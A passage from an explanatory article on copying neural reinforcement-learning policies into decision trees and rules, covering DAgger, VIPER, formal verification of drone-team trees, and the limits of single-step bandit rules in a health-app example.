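Garrido-Merchán found that DAgger had a large effect on the simulated moon landing. Plain copies crashed, scoring between −467 and −240, even as finer thresholds raised their agreement with the network on states the network had visited. With DAgger and the finest thresholds, the score reached 155, compared with 221 for the network. But DAgger isn't enough when the rules are too coarse. On CartPole, a list of nine clauses agreed with the network in about 90% of states but scored only about 210, compared with 473 for a list of about 34 clauses and 490 for the network.

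DAgger is harder to use on a live bandit because, without a simulator, collecting the copy's contexts means letting it make mistakes with real users. A bandit policy trained only on immediate reward is also a poor one to imitate when actions change later contexts. If a user is annoyed, sending a prompt and staying silent both earn nothing in that round, so the policy does not learn to prefer silence, and a copy trained with DAgger would have the same flaw.

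### VIPER: weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger counts all disagreements equally. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, keep its loop but make the learner concentrate on states where a wrong action is expensive. Their method, VIPER, gives each state the weight

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward expected from taking action $a$ and following the teacher from then on, and $V(s)$ is the total for the teacher's own action. The program resamples the collected states in proportion to their weights and fits an ordinary decision tree to the result.

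Suppose one more prompt would make a certain user mute the app and lose 30 future rewards, which gives that context a weight of 30. In an ordinary context, the worst arm might lose only 0.3. Weighting then makes the first context appear 100 times as often in the tree's training data, relative to the second, as it otherwise would. The weight is always based on the worst arm, so with several arms it exaggerates the loss from choosing the second-best one.

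In a small corridor problem from Bastani and colleagues, the copy of the teacher that makes fewer mistakes earns far less reward than a second copy. The teacher walks left almost to the end of the corridor, then turns down to collect a reward of $T$. The first copy always walks left, so it matches the teacher at every step except the turn, and it earns nothing. The other always walks right and disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere, but it reaches a reward at the other end that is less than 1 smaller than $T$.

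On the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that matched the teacher's perfect score, using a few numbers describing the ball and paddle instead of the image. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. A three-node tree was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network, so weighting doesn't guarantee a readable tree. The theoretical guarantee of Bastani and colleagues applies to a related method rather than to VIPER's trees, because standard tree learning doesn't meet the guarantee's conditions.

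Their main aim was to prove properties of the trees. In a simplified Pong, they used a solver to look for any starting position from which a 31-node tree would lose. It found one near the edge of the screen. They added a branch to handle that case, and the solver then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The pole-balancing proof was more limited, since it covered only the first ten steps and used a linear approximation of the physics.

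*MAVIPER* (2022) extended VIPER to several agents, but other papers have found limits in the method. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that copying a teacher produces poor policies when a tree can't approximate it well. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. According to *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the method doesn't scale well to many input dimensions or continuous control.

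The weights may also matter less than the Pong result suggests. In Garrido-Merchán's tests on CartPole, unweighted DAgger trees beat his clause lists by 78.5 points, and VIPER trees beat them by 76.2. But his network did not estimate long-run rewards, so he had to approximate the weights.

### Judging a tree by whether the pole stays up

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) trained a decision tree to copy a network that balances a pole by pushing a cart with a continuously variable force. The tree has a maximum depth of seven, so it has at most 128 leaves, each with a fixed force. They evaluated the tree mainly by having it control the cart, and it kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes, as the network did.

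They added random noise to the network's actions while collecting data, rather than using DAgger's loop. The noise pushed the pole close to falling, and they recorded how the network recovered. A bandit's exploration can have a similar benefit, since randomly chosen arms lead to contexts that its greedy choices would seldom produce.

The tree could stay small because Al-Tamari and Kadour gave it an extra feature, "pole urgency", which adds the pole's angle to a multiple of its angular velocity. A single threshold on this sum makes a diagonal boundary that would otherwise take many splits to approximate.

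To assess fidelity, the paper plots the tree's forces against the network's but reports no numerical measure of their agreement. In plots of the running system, the tree rapidly switches the direction of its force, while the network's control is smooth. The success rate doesn't measure this difference, but the rapid switching could cause severe wear on a real machine.

They also write that the simulation proves the system's stability, but 50 successes without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The reported swing of about ±0.5 radians can't be right either, since an episode ends if the pole passes ±0.209 radians.

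### Verifying trees copied from a team of drones

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, used decision trees to copy neural policies that steer simulated drones on a 20-by-20 grid. The drones exchange messages and try to capture three targets without colliding. The trees for a team of five have a depth of 15 and about 1,800 internal nodes per drone. They matched the networks' actions in 78.2% of held-out cases with the raw observations alone, and in 97.9% after hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, were added.

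Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a system that moves at random between states. The team met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five about safety. They then ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes to check some of the results:

| Event | Requirement | Tree model | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
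| Crossing the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Keeping a minimum distance throughout | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Capturing at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| Capturing all targets within 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The other failure was role specialization, at 68.8% against a requirement of 75%. (Farooq and Iqbal also report a task success rate of 73.8% for the networks, without explaining how it fits with the 48.2% in the last row.)

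These probabilities are for a simplified model of the trees. At each leaf, the model takes the tree's action with a probability based on how often that leaf is right, and otherwise takes a random action. For collisions, it represents two drones at a time and replaces the rest with averages from 1,000 simulated runs. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that the results are therefore not guaranteed upper limits on the risk.

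A tree with 1,800 questions is also too large to read as a whole, so for audits they suggest extracting subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves.

### When a proof about the tree covers the policy

A proof about a tree applies to the original policy only if the tree replaces that policy, or if we can bound the disagreement between the two tightly enough. In the simplified Pong of Bastani and colleagues, the solver found a position from which the tree loses but the network does not. A network can also lose from a position where the tree does not, so we learn little about a network that is still in use by proving that the tree never loses.

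Farooq and Iqbal give a bound for this case. If a bad event has probability $\hat p$ under the tree, its probability under the network is at most

$$\hat p+H\varepsilon,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ the disagreement rate. The reasoning is that the two systems behave identically until they first disagree. For the drones, this gives $0.003+200\times0.021=4.2$, which is useless as a limit on a probability. To show a collision risk below 1% this way, the disagreement rate would have to be under 0.0035%, or about one step in 29,000.

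The main evidence about the networks is therefore the simulation, which suggests that they are about as safe as the trees, perhaps because only 7% of the disagreements occur when drones are close to colliding. But the same simulation would have given a collision rate of 0.2% without any tree.

A property of single choices that is proved for the tree also holds for the original policy if the two agree in every context the property covers. Suppose someone proves that the app's tree never sends a walk prompt in a storm. Because storms are rare, the tree could have high fidelity overall and still disagree with the policy in storms. If an exhaustive search found no storm in which they disagree, the proof would apply to the policy too. It would be simpler to run the tree in place of the policy, or to block walk prompts in storms whatever the policy chooses.

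### What single-step rules leave out

Even with its estimated reward, a rule such as "if raining, stretch" covers only the next half hour. *Bi-Level Contextual Bandits for Individualized Resource Allocation under Delayed Feedback* (2025) notes that contextual bandits often assume immediate feedback, although tutoring, job training and medical treatment take time to work. It adds that such programmes may need pauses between treatments for ethical reasons. A rule can enforce a pause only if the context includes the time since the last treatment.

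If the context leaves out the history, following a rule can also make it worse than the alternative. Suppose a prompt works 70% of the time for users who have had few prompts lately and 20% of the time for those who have had many, while sending nothing works 40% of the time for both. If the app doesn't record recent prompts, both groups share the same context. When half of the users have had many prompts, a prompt works 45% of the time on average, so the rule is to send one. Following this rule increases the share of users who have had many prompts. Once that share reaches 80%, the average falls to 30% and sending nothing is better, even though the recorded context hasn't changed.

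*Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) reports that recently deployed health apps deal with this through hand-made features such as the recent dose of treatment. With such a feature, the rule can be "if few recent prompts, send one; else stay silent", which chooses the right action for both groups. But the feature depends on the app's earlier choices, so a copy that prompts too often will again reach contexts that are rare in the original log. The paper goes beyond such features by modeling how the app's actions and patients' decisions to follow the treatment affect patients' later engagement.

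Plans are harder to recognize in a rule. The clause "If annoyed, no message" makes sense because the user will then welcome the next prompt, which the clause doesn't mention. In the current round, sending no message earns 0, the same as prompting an annoyed user. An editor who judged each clause by its immediate reward would therefore delete this one as useless, and the app's expected loss over 100 rounds would rise from 2.0 back to 37.2.
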